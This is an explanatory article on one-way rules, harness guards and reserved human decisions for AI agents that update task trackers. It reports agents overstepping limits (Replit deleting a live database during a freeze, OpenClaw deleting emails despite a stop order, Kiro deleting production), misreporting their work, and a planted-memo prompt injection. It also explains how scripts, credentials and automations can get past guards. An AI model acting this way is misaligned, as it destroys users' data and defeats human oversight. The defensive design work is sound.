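# One-way rules for AI agents: letting a model advance work while humans keep the final decision

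## What a one-way rule is

A one-way rule is a limit, written into software, that lets an AI agent change something in one direction but not the other. The agent might be able to raise a task's progress figure but not lower it, or add lines to a record but not erase them. The formal name is "monotonic constraint", from the mathematical term for a quantity that only rises or only falls. Teams often combine these rules with limits that reserve certain decisions for a human. For example, the agent does the work and reports on it, and a person declares it complete.

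### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email, and it stops after one answer. To let it act, a developer gives the model descriptions of some operations, known as tools, and writes a program around the model that can carry those operations out. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run one of them: the name of the tool and the values to run it with. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the sequence, which for an agent that updates a record of work goes like this:

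1. The program sends the model the user's instruction and the list of tools.
2. The model's output contains a tool call, for instance "set progress, ticket 214, value 60".
3. The program reads the call and runs the operation.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model produces another tool call or a final answer. The loop runs until the calls stop.

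The program around the model is called the harness. Step 3 is the important one here because ordinary code receives the model's request before the operation runs, and can pass the call on, refuse it, or hold it until a human answers. The model never runs anything itself. It receives only a tool's description and result, not the tool's code, so a refusal reaches it as text. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, are an exception. With these, the developer's program usually receives the call and its result together, too late to refuse the call.

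An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and the harness working together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) warns that many agent-related terms have no universally accepted definition, and some engineers use "agent" more narrowly, for a single run on a single task. In the broad sense used here, two agents built on the same model can work under quite different limits, because the harness sets those limits.

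### The ticket

Software teams track their work in a task tracker such as Jira or Linear. Each item, called a ticket, has a description, notes and a status. A ticket's state is its recorded condition, including its status, and a change of state is called a transition. Suppose a tracker has four statuses, in order: "to do", "in progress", "in review" and "done". Each ticket also has a progress figure from 0 to 100.

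A human hands an agent a ticket about an export button that produces an empty file. The agent reads the code, writes a fix and keeps the ticket up to date through tool calls. The team has set these limits:

| Tool call from the agent | Does it go through? |
|---|---|
| Add a note | Yes |
| Delete or rewrite a note | No |
| Raise progress from 40 to 60 | Yes |
| Lower progress from 60 to 40 | No |
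| Move the ticket from "in progress" to "in review" | Yes |
| Move it from "in review" back to "in progress" | No |
| Move it from "in review" to "done" | No |

The limits apply only to the agent's changes. A human reviewer who finds the export still broken can send the ticket back to "in progress" and reset the figure to 30. The agent then continues upward from there.

Some teams already work roughly this way. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a system at OpenAI that gives every open ticket on a Linear board its own coding agent. Under the specification, a successful run may end at a handoff status such as "Human Review" instead of "Done". This only partly resembles a one-way rule, because the agent typically changes the ticket's status itself, using logic in its prompt and tools. A written instruction to stop at review is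 weaker than code that prevents the agent from going further.

### Direction, ceiling and reserved decision

Three different limits produce the refusals in the table. They are easy to confuse because the agent sees the same "not permitted" for each one.

A one-way rule compares the new value with the old one. For a ticket's progress figure, the agent's call goes through only if the new figure is at least as high as the current one. The values therefore need an order, which numbers already have but someone has to define for statuses. If the ticket has no other limits, the agent can raise progress from 0 to 100 and move the status to "done" within a minute, because the rule allows every upward move. The rule also doesn't ensure that the figure is accurate. If the agent sets progress to 90 and then discovers that half the work remains, it cannot lower the figure and has to leave a note asking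 a human to do it.

A ceiling is the furthest state the agent may reach by itself. The check compares the new state with a fixed limit and ignores the old state. With a ceiling at "in review" and no other rule, the agent may move the ticket back and forth between "to do" and "in review", lower the progress figure and delete its notes, but it cannot move the ticket to "done". A ceiling on the agent does not determine who or what else may go past it. For example, a test program might move the ticket to "done" as soon as the fix passes every test, without any human decision and without the agent exceeding its ceiling.

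A reserved decision is a transition that only a human may make. If only a human may move the ticket to "done", the test program has to wait as well. When the statuses form a straight line, this also gives the agent a ceiling at the status just before the reserved transition, which is probably why the two are so often confused. But if the tracker has a status outside that line, a decision can be reserved without giving the agent a ceiling or limiting it to one direction. For example, the team might let the agent move tickets freely among all four statuses, backwards as well as forwards and including "done", but reserve a fifth status, "cancelled", for humans, because dropping a customer's request is a business decision.

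Real trackers normally have more than one final status. The specification that Kotliarskyi and colleagues published treats "closed", "cancelled", "duplicate" and "done" as final by default. If a team reserved only "done" for humans, an agent could still get rid of a ticket by marking it a duplicate. Such gaps become hard to spot by eye as statuses and tools are added, which is the reason to check the rules formally.

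Jira uses different features to enforce different limits. According to Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira*, a condition on a transition restricts the stages at which an agent can act, which is enough to build a ceiling. For a reserved decision, Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* describes an approval step that holds the ticket in its status until a named person approves or declines, and Jira records who decided and when. Atlassian also documents a setting that restricts actions such as "transition", "resolve" and "close" to chosen users. To enforce a direction, the team has to keep the backward transition and add a condition that blocks the agent's account, because removing the transition would bind the human reviewers too. Atlassian points out that attaching an agent to a transition only sets when the agent runs, and that human approval is a separate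 control.

Giving a task a human owner does not by itself reserve a decision for that person. When a user delegates a ticket to an agent in Linear, the user remains the ticket's primary assignee under Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* (2025). Linear's *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* explains that this is because an agent cannot be held accountable. The user therefore answers for the result, but the agent could still be allowed to move the ticket to "done".

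### Rules on the work and rules on the agent

The rules described so far limit the state of the work, but one-way rules can also limit what the agent can do. A capability is one operation on one resource that the agent is currently allowed to perform, such as posting a comment on ticket 214. A permission ratchet is a one-way rule that lets the agent's set of capabilities shrink during a task but not grow. Suppose the export ticket has a file of customer records attached. Once the agent opens the file, the harness refuses every later call that would send data outside the company. The agent can now do less, although the ticket's status and progress figure have not changed.

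The two sorts of rule also differ in how long they last. A rule on the progress figure applies to the ticket, so it still holds when another agent takes over, whereas a permission ratchet lasts only for a single run. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a design for the internet company Cloudflare in which an agent regains lost capabilities only when someone authorizes a new task.

Both kinds of rule are much older than AI agents. An append-only log is a common example of a rule on state. Programs may add entries to the end of the log but may not change or remove earlier ones, so they correct a wrong entry by adding another, as in bookkeeping. The rule restricts only the direction of change. It doesn't limit how far a program can go or reserve a decision for anyone. Silverlock includes an append-only log in his design to record what agents do. Its entries come from control points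 outside the model, because an attacker who can influence the model's actions can also influence its account of them. Calling a log append-only does not stop an administrator with access to the disk from altering it. Silverlock adds that if an organization needs evidence of tampering, the storage system has to provide it.

A familiar example for permissions is a server program that gives up its administrator rights. On Unix-like systems, an ordinary program cannot, by default, open the low-numbered network ports that web traffic uses, so a web server starts with full administrator rights and opens the port. The process that will handle visitors' requests then switches to an ordinary user account. If the programmer has made the switch permanent, the operating system refuses if that process later tries to switch back. (A temporary switch also exists, and programmers have confused the two.)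 An attacker who later takes control of the process gets only the rights of the ordinary account. The programmer doesn't have to foresee the attack, only to know that the process will never again need the rights it gave up.

### What the rules are for

The most obvious purpose of a one-way rule is to contain mistakes. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, an agent working on the export ticket can write a fix and report success while the file still comes out empty. Because only a person can mark the ticket "done", it stays in review until someone tries the button. The rule limits only the status the agent can set, so the agent can still write "finished and tested" in a note, and a hurried reviewer may believe it.

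A second reason is that an agent can misread its instructions. For example, a manager writes "close out the export work this week", meaning that the team should finish it, and an agent closes every open ticket with "export" in its title. Atlassian, which sells a system where agents work, argues that the limit belongs in such a system because an agent can forget, misread or override instructions. Even an agent that reads a policy carefully can act in a way the policy's writers did not intend. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the policy it had to follow. The result was better for the customer, but it counted as a failure under the test as written.

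Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model treats them as part of its task. Silverlock describes a hypothetical case in which a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two internal ledgers. A memo in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The agent tries to comply, but the harness refuses because the agent lost access to support cases before the protected report reached it. This was not a trial against real attackers, but the logic is sound as far as it goes, because the refusal does not depend on the model recognizing the trick. Atlassian filters the input to some of its agents but concedes that no filter catches everything.

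A planted sentence such as "mark this as done" could move the export ticket no further than "in review". It could still lead the model to write false notes and set the progress figure to 100, and the reviewer would see both when deciding.

A rule that blocks bad actions without assessing each one will block some good ones too. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet blocks harmless actions along with malicious ones, and Atlassian warns that too many approval steps leave agents idle and people approving without reading. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found their early, rigid workflow too limiting and moved towards giving agents objectives instead of strict transitions, though humans still review the results.

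## How to check that an agent cannot reach a reserved state

A team can check its limits for gaps by writing them as a small mathematical model and having a program search for a way to reach "done" without going through a human.

### States, order and actors

The model has a set of states, an order on them, and a table that lists each transition with the actors who may make it. An actor is the agent, a human, or an automation, which is a tracker rule that changes tickets by itself.

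The order is written s ≤ s′, which means that state s′ is at least as far along as state s. It has to be a partial order, which requires that:

- s ≤ s for every state;
- if s ≤ s′ and s′ ≤ s″, then s ≤ s″;
- two different states never satisfy both s ≤ s′ and s′ ≤ s.

"Partial" means some pairs of states may have no order between them. For example, "done" and "cancelled" both come after "in review", but neither comes after the other.

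The one-way rule requires that s ≤ s′ for every transition from s to s′ that the agent may make. The rule applies to single moves, but it also limits sequences of moves. If the agent moves a ticket from a to b and then from b to c, then a ≤ b and b ≤ c, so a ≤ c. The same argument holds for any number of moves. By the third condition, the agent can never, on its own, return a ticket to a status it has left.

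The rule does not apply to moves made by humans. If it did, reviewers could only approve a faulty ticket or leave it in review forever. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design with a similar exception. Agents only propose changes, and a central program commits those that satisfy a list of rules. Humans may commit a change that breaks the rules, as long as they submit it in the right format.

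For the export ticket, with "backlog" as its first status, the order is backlog ≤ in progress ≤ in review ≤ done. This is the full table:

| From | To | Who may make the move |
|---|---|---|
| backlog | in progress | agent or human |
| in progress | in review | agent or human |
| in review | done | human |
| in review | in progress | human |
| in progress | backlog | human |
| done | in progress | human |

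Nobody may make a move that is missing from the table, such as a jump from "backlog" to "done". The guard is the piece of code that applies the table to each request:

```
move(ticket, target, caller):
    actor   = role of the account that sent the request
    current = status of the ticket, read from the tracker
    if actor or current is missing:               refuse
    if (current, target) is not in TABLE:         refuse
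    if actor is not in TABLE[current, target]:    refuse
    if actor is agent and not current <= target:  refuse
    if the status is still current:  set it to target, log the move
    otherwise:                       refuse
```

The direction check is redundant while the table is correct. It is there in case someone later adds "agent" to a backward row by mistake.

The guard takes the actor and the current status from the system's own records because the model's output is not evidence of either. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general guard for customer service agents, built on the same principle. A planted note that a customer has already approved an exchange has no effect, since the guard checks for a recorded confirmation. It also blocks the call if data it needs is missing or malformed. In tests with five language models, unguarded agents carried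 out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and guarded agents carried out none. Because the guard is designed to block such calls, the more informative result is its effect on task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it when refusals came with an explanation, which was not a significant difference.

The guard must make its last check and write the new status in one indivisible step. Suppose the guard reads "in progress" and approves the agent's move to "in review", but a human moves the ticket back to "backlog" before the guard writes the new status. The agent's move would then overwrite the human's. Sterling gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000, each checking its own spending without seeing the other's. One spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, so both pass their checks but together they overspend by $5,000.

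### The reachability test

To check the table, a program does the following:

1. It deletes every transition that only a human may make.
2. It starts at "backlog", follows every remaining transition, and marks each status it reaches until it finds no new ones.
3. If it has marked "done", the rule fails, and the route it took shows how.

The deletion leaves only the first two rows of the export ticket's table. The search marks "backlog", "in progress" and "in review", and then stops.

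The search did not mark "done", which proves that every path to "done" contains a human decision. If a path had no human decision, the program would have deleted none of its transitions, and the search would have followed them to "done" and marked it. The proof holds for paths of any length, including those that circle between statuses. It also holds however the agent chooses its moves, because a model that follows an attacker's instructions has the same transitions available as one that follows the team's.

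However, the test passes even if the human decision comes early in the path. For example, it passes when only a human may start a ticket but the agent may make every later move, including the one to "done". If the team wants a human to make the final decision, it also has to check that every row ending in "done" lists only humans. The export ticket's table passes this check too.

The looser test is useful when a human approves the work and a program then carries out the last step, such as merging a code change. In that setup, the agent might edit the code after the human has looked at it, which would leave the approval out of date. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact content, so the approval no longer counts if the content changes.

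Their design also requires an approval step on every path to an irreversible action. When a single step lies on all the paths, graph theorists say that it "dominates" the action. If different branches need different approvals, the steps together must cover every branch. Bindschaedler and colleagues' checking program made no errors on 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval step, the wrong type of step or a step that covered only some branches. They describe this as a unit test of the algorithm, and it did not test whether a real agent could get around the approval. Their method also needs plans without loops, so a plan with retries has to be written out as a finite sequence. The search on the ticket handles loops directly because it never needs to visit a status twice.

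This check requires a complete table of transitions. When nobody can write one, as with a household robot, researchers can only estimate the risk. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) also defines safety as never reaching an unsafe state, but it learns transition probabilities from recorded runs and intervenes when the estimated chance of staying safe drops too low. When the intervention was to prompt the agent again, unsafe behavior by household agents fell by about 65%. That reduction may be useful where no proof is possible, but a ticket tracker has a finite set of transitions that people wrote, so a team can prove whether an agent can reach a reserved state.

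### An automation that opens a hole

Suppose the team splits the export ticket into subtasks and lets the agent close those itself, because they are small. Someone then adds a common automation that moves a parent ticket to "Done" when its last open subtask moves to "Done". Atlassian's *Automation in Jira tutorials* include instructions for it. The agent can now close the parent ticket by closing the last subtask, even though nobody has changed its permissions on the parent.

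To test this, the model needs a state that covers both tickets. With one subtask, a state is a pair (parent status, subtask status), which gives 4 × 4 = 16 states. The agent can now make the subtask's move from "in review" to "done", and there is a new row for the automation: from any parent status, if all subtasks are done, to parent "done". The program deletes the transitions that only humans may make, and the automation's row stays. From (backlog, backlog), the search finds this route:

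1. The agent starts the subtask: (backlog, in progress).
2. The agent sends it to review: (backlog, in review).
3. The agent closes it: (backlog, done).
4. The automation closes the parent: (done, done).

The parent ticket has gone straight from "backlog" to "done" without a human decision, although the agent never touched it and only moved the subtask forwards. A ticket with no subtasks is not safe either if the agent can create them, because the agent could add a trivial one, close it, and trigger the automation.

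A guard that blocks only the agent's account would miss a change made by an automation. According to Atlassian's *Automation basics*, Jira's history attributes such a change by default to a user called "Automation for Jira". A guard that allows only listed humans would block that account, if the automation's changes pass through the guard. But anyone who can edit the automation can make it act as a different user, so a human's name in the history doesn't prove that a human made the decision.

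Reserving "done" for humans on the subtasks as well makes the reachability test pass, because a person has to close the last subtask. But that person has judged only the subtask and may not know that closing it also closes the parent. The design still fails the stricter check, because one of the rows ending in "done" lists an automation.

A better repair is to have the automation move the parent to "in review" instead. Duong Nguyen Hong (2026) asked on Atlassian's forum how to set this up, in *How to automatically transition issue status when all sub-tasks are completed?* With that change, the search gets no further than (in review, done). The automation must also run only if the parent has not yet reached review. Otherwise, closing a late subtask would move a finished parent from "done" back to "in review" and undo a human's decision.

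The number of combined states grows quickly with the number of subtasks. Ten subtasks and their parent have 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, which an ordinary computer can still search. For larger cases, the team can simplify the model by letting the automation run at any time, regardless of its condition. The simplified model contains every real route plus some impossible ones. If the search cannot reach "done" in this model, no real route exists, but any route it finds might be one of the impossible ones.

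The test also works on other people's published tables. Agent Queue's *Models and State Machine Specification* describes software that assigns tasks to agents. If you delete the human events from its table, a task can still go from "defined" to "ready", "assigned", "in progress" and "completed", because the agent's report of success triggers the last move. This may be intended, since human approval is a setting on each task and is off by default. But the table doesn't include that setting, so the search can't show whether turning it on prevents this. The team would have to add the setting to the state and then check whether the agent can change it.

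### From the table to the running system

The proof is about the table, so it protects the ticket only if the running software follows the table. According to its documentation, Agent Queue logs a warning when it meets a transition that its table forbids, then makes the change anyway. The documentation also contradicts itself about what happens when a human approves a plan. In the diagram, approval completes the task, but in the table, the task goes back to "in progress" until the subtasks are complete. A team that checked only one of these could prove something that isn't true of the running software.

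The review software in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) stops with an error on an illegal transition. Teams can test such refusals by attempting forbidden transitions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests of this kind for a system that keeps coding agents from starting a phase until the previous one has ended. These tests can reveal a mismatch between the table and the code, but they cannot rule out other mismatches.

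Sankar and colleagues went further and wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that their guard allows a call only if the policy does. This guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the guard and the guard reads accurate data. The next section covers where to put the guard so that no call bypasses it.

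### What a guard can and cannot enforce

Some requirements are beyond any guard, however carefully a team builds it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limit for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. His argument has three parts:

- The monitor sees only one run of the program, so the policy has to be something that each run either satisfies or violates by itself.
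- The monitor cannot see future steps. If the steps so far violate the policy, it has to act at once, because the program might stop there and never put things right.
- If a run violates the policy, the monitor has to be able to detect this after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, meaning that some bad thing never happens. Schneider concluded that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. His monitor terminates the program, whereas a harness usually returns a refusal and lets the agent try something else. He showed that giving monitors this option does not let them enforce any more policies.

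"The agent never marks the ticket done" is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite step and the guard can refuse that step. "Every ticket in review eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A monitor can never establish a violation of it, because the decision could still come however long the ticket has waited. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

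A deadline doesn't solve the problem. "A reviewer decides within three days" is a safety property, since it is violated at a definite moment, but the guard cannot stop the three days from passing without a decision. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In its example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for a period after a failure, because it controls the logins. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery follows each request within three units of time, because it can't stop time from passing or make the delivery happen. Likewise, the guard on the export ticket can keep the ticket in review, but it cannot make anyone review it.

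Refusing more actions never violates a safety property. Schneider points out the extreme case, a policy that allows no runs at all. An agent that does nothing satisfies every one-way rule, but its ticket never leaves the backlog. To catch a table that blocks all progress, the team can run a second search that includes the human transitions and check that "done" is reachable from every status. The export ticket's table passes, so the work can finish, though the check doesn't guarantee that it will. Limits on retries also help. The system in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* allows three automatic fix attempts in each phase and then calls in a human, so the agent cannot keep retrying there indefinitely.

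The proof also doesn't cover whether the agent's reports are true. In the model, "in review" is a label, and the agent can attach it to a fix that does nothing. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a step counts as done only if it has a valid receipt. In the version with real tools, the receipt is a tool call whose output carries the current work-order number, and the agent's statement that it has finished doesn't count. For the export ticket, the guard could require a recorded test run on the latest version of the code before the move to "in review". The record would show that the tests ran, but the tests might not check the export button.

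Formal policies also leave out some written rules. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the parts of the written customer service policies that a guard on tool calls can enforce. They then had a language model judge whether each conversation broke the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with the guard and its explanations. These figures are rough because the judge can make mistakes, but they suggest that a good deal of misconduct happens outside the formal rules.

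### Correcting progress that only rises

A strict one-way rule can also keep false information in place. If the agent has set the export ticket's progress to 90 and the accurate figure is 45, the guard rejects the lower number. The rule cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to hide completed work.

One remedy is to ask a human to lower the figure. The rule stays simple, and somebody looks at the reason for the change. But the request adds to the decisions that person already has to make, and the false 90 stays visible until they respond. A manager who checks the ticket before then may promise the customer a fix for tomorrow.

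The other remedy is to apply the one-way rule to the record of progress instead of the figure. The record becomes an append-only log, in which the agent corrects an old entry by adding a new one:

| Entry | Progress | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Export works in testing |
| 2 | 45 | Replaces entry 1: file still empty for half of the customers |

The tracker now displays 45, but anyone can see that the agent earlier claimed 90, because new entries are added to the record without removing old ones. Sterling uses an append-only record for decisions. His central program adds one entry for each proposal, including those it refuses, and never changes an entry afterwards.

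The simplest data type of this sort is the grow-only set, a set that only allows adding elements. It comes from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several computers at once. Each computer keeps its own copy and can add to it without contacting the others. When two computers reconnect, they combine their copies by taking the union. If one holds {1, 2} and the other {1, 3}, both end up with {1, 2, 3}, regardless of which one sends first or how many times they repeat the exchange. The sets are ordered by inclusion, so A ≤ B if B contains everything in A. This order is partial because neither {1, 2} nor {1, 3} contains the other.

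An agent cannot delete a mistaken entry from a grow-only set, but it can add that entry to a second grow-only set that lists withdrawn entries. The current record is everything in the first set that is not in the second, so it can shrink even though neither set does. A withdrawn entry can never be restored, so an agent that withdraws one by mistake has to add the information again as a new entry.

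Two agents might also correct the same entry at the same time, one to 45 and the other to 60. The union keeps both corrections but doesn't rank them, so the team needs another rule, such as displaying the lower figure until a human decides.

For a progress figure, correcting entries are probably the better choice, because people see bad news immediately and the original claim stays visible. However, adding an entry of 45 after a mistaken 80 doesn't undo anything the 80 triggered, such as an automated email to the customer. For a status, a request to a human is often safer, since a reviewer may already be working on the ticket that the agent is trying to pull back. The agent can still add a note to the ticket straight away, so the reviewer knows about the fault before deciding.

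## Where the rule is enforced

The proof in the last section covers only the changes that pass through the guard. If the agent can also change the ticket some other way, for example with a script or through the tracker's website, the guard can't block those changes. A rule holds only if every way of changing the ticket's state goes through the guard.

A team can put the rule in five places, listed here from weakest to strongest:

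| Where the rule sits | What gets checked | Information available to the check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | None, because no code runs | Any case where the model loses, misreads or overrides the rule |
| List of tools | The tool's name and the values in the call | One call at a time | Other tools that can reach the ticket |
| Harness | Each tool call, before it runs | The call and the history of the run | Changes that scripts and other programs make |
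| Service or database | Each change to the stored ticket | Old status, new status, account | An agent that uses a human's account |
| Credential | Whether the account may perform the operation | The account's permissions | A second credential within the agent's reach |

### The prompt

For the export ticket, the prompt could include the sentence "You may move this ticket as far as 'in review', but never mark it done." The model will usually comply, but when it doesn't, no code blocks the call.

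In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding platform. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. As Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025), the agent deleted the live database anyway, with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Lemkin had told the agent 11 times in plain language not to make changes. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture that uses the case, points out that the freeze consisted only of words, while the agent's credential worked on both the test and live systems.

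The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said the agent had hallucinated that answer.

The second incident involved Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her instruction: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails without asking. Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to its host computer and shut it down. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake",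 because she had tested the agent only on a small inbox.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software compresses the earlier part of a conversation that has outgrown the amount of text a model can take in. She believes her instruction was lost in that step. This is plausible, but it's her own diagnosis. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told other users that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed some. The agent later replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it. But she had just restated the rule in her question, so the reply is weak evidence that the model still had the rule during the deletions.

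The agent also reported that it had saved the rule in its memory file as a "hard rule", but that is still only text for the model to read. A harness that held every deletion until Yue answered would have stopped the first one, whether or not her instruction survived compaction.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measures how agents behave when only their instructions limit them. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions, and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks for help with code that won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there from the user's account.

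The test environment deliberately left the unauthorized actions technically possible. It included a simulated user who answered questions but didn't volunteer where the limits were. The researchers ran each task once for every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. A language model judged the results. A human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorization.

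Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, though more reasoning effort made almost no difference. The rate was 19.1% among completed tasks, so completing a task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its limits. In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorized actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%), so even a perfect defense against prompt injection would leave many unauthorized actions.

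The rate was lower when the agent consulted the user before finishing, at 14.0% compared with 21.6%. But the agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't show that requiring them to ask would have the same effect.

The tasks come from situations where agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. Some limits are also implicit, as in the forum example, so the figure doesn't show how often agents break an explicit ban such as "never mark it done". But Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorized actions on each task's list and would have missed any others. Even the lowest failure rate in the study, one run in ten, is far too high for a decision that a team wants to reserve for humans.

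### The list of tools

A stronger option is to give the agent no tool that can complete a ticket. The export ticket's agent could get this one:

```
report_progress(
    ticket:   number of the ticket
    percent:  0 to 100
    status:   "in progress" or "in review"
    note:     text
)
```

The tool has no option for "done". The model outputs text, so it could still produce a call with that value. The harness therefore has to reject any call that doesn't match the tool's description. As long as it does, the model cannot use this tool to complete the ticket, regardless of what is in or missing from its context.

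A list of permitted values can limit how far the agent advances a ticket, but it can't stop the agent from moving the ticket backward. For example, 40 percent is valid whether the ticket is currently at 30 or 60. The team could prevent decreases by replacing "percent" with "points to add", from 1 to 100. Status is harder to protect, because a call with "in review" would move a ticket back if a human had already marked it "done". The code behind the tool therefore has to read the current status before it changes anything.

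The agent may have other tools that reach the ticket. Coding agents usually need a tool that runs commands, to test their work. An agent could use it to send a request straight to the tracker, with an access key from a configuration file. According to @IT, coding agents run with their user's file permissions and inherit the user's cloud keys and database connections. When an agent has this kind of access, leaving "done" out of one tool makes the mistake less likely but still possible.

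### The harness

The guard from the last section can run in the harness. It can compare a ticket's new status with its old one, which a list of permitted values cannot do. It has access to the run's history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier, as in Silverlock's design for Cloudflare. It can also pause a tool call while a human decides.

However, the harness checks only tool calls. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the harness receives the call to run the script, but the script's own requests to the tracker don't pass through the harness, so its permission rules don't apply to them. One example, from the UT Austin lecture, is a program that sends grades to Canvas, a system for managing university courses. The operating system can restrict which files and network addresses a script can reach, so the team could block scripts from the tracker completely. But according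 to the lecture, the operating system can't distinguish a right grade from a wrong one, and it couldn't distinguish "in review" from "done" either.

The harness also cannot combine its last check and the change into one indivisible step on its own, because it sends the change to the tracker as a separate request. For that, it needs a tracker that accepts conditional requests, such as "set this to 'in review' if it is still 'in progress'".

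Some harnesses use a second language model to check whether a call is safe. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services advises against relying on this check alone, because hostile text could lead the model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. It says fixed rules should ultimately determine which calls need approval.

A rule in the harness also has to exist in every other harness that connects to the tracker. If a colleague later connects an agent with a different harness, the rule won't apply to that agent.

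### The service or database

The team can avoid this duplication by putting the rule where the ticket is stored:

```
before any change to a ticket's status:
    role = role of the account making the change
    if new status is "done" and role is not human:   refuse
    if role is agent and not old status <= new status:  refuse
```

This check runs whether the change comes from a harness, a script, the website or another agent. It also stops the automation from the last section that closed the parent ticket. A database can check and apply a change in one indivisible step, which a harness can't do without help.

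Unlike the harness, the check does not have the conversation. It has only the old status, the new status and the account, so it cannot respond differently when the agent has just read a suspicious note. Its main weakness is that if the agent logs in as a human, its role is "human" and the change goes through.

The same problem can arise without a shared password. Many web applications connect to their database through a single account for all users, so the database cannot identify who requested a change. The check then belongs in the application's code, which can identify the logged-in user. The agent must not be able to write to the database directly, and it must not have administrator rights, because an administrator can remove the check.

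A team that rents its tracker usually cannot add code to the database, so it depends on the vendor's settings, such as the conditions on transitions in Jira.

### The credential

A credential is the password, key or token that a program uses to prove which account it is acting for. For the export ticket, the agent would get its own account, with permission to add notes, raise progress and send tickets to review, but not to mark them "done". Some trackers offer only a broad permission such as "edit tickets". In that case, the team can keep the tracker's key in a small separate program that performs only the permitted operations, and have the agent send its requests to that program.

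Account permissions are the strongest place to enforce the rule because they still work when enforcement elsewhere fails. Even if the model loses its instructions, finds another tool or runs a script, the service rejects the request because the account lacks permission.

Replit changed its product along these lines. Its apps had previously used one database for both testing and live data, according to *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, an account from Lemkin's company, SaaStr. An agent that could change test records could therefore also delete live ones. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate test data from live data.

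Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement, in which the agent can change the test database but can only read live data, through a read-only copy. The database address in the agent's sessions leads to the test database, and the published app uses a different address. A freeze on the live database would therefore hold even if the model ignored every instruction.

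Structural changes to the test database reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this decision is reserved for the user. A careless user can still lose data. For example, if they don't confirm that a table has been renamed, publishing drops its contents.

Credentials protect little if an agent inherits more rights than its task needs. According to @IT, an Amazon engineer used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting service. Kiro had rights equivalent to an operator's, and it deleted the production environment to rebuild it. The service was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. The same problem arises if the agent's own account cannot close tickets but the agent can read a file containing an administrator's key. The restriction then depends on the agent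 not using that key.

### What existing permission systems do

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals, most of them research papers, for systems that let users set permissions for their agents. Twelve enforce the permissions deterministically, which means that ordinary code or the user, rather than a language model, decides whether a call violates them. Three of the twelve ask the user. Calling those three deterministic is a little generous, because the code always stops the call but the user may answer the same question differently on different days.

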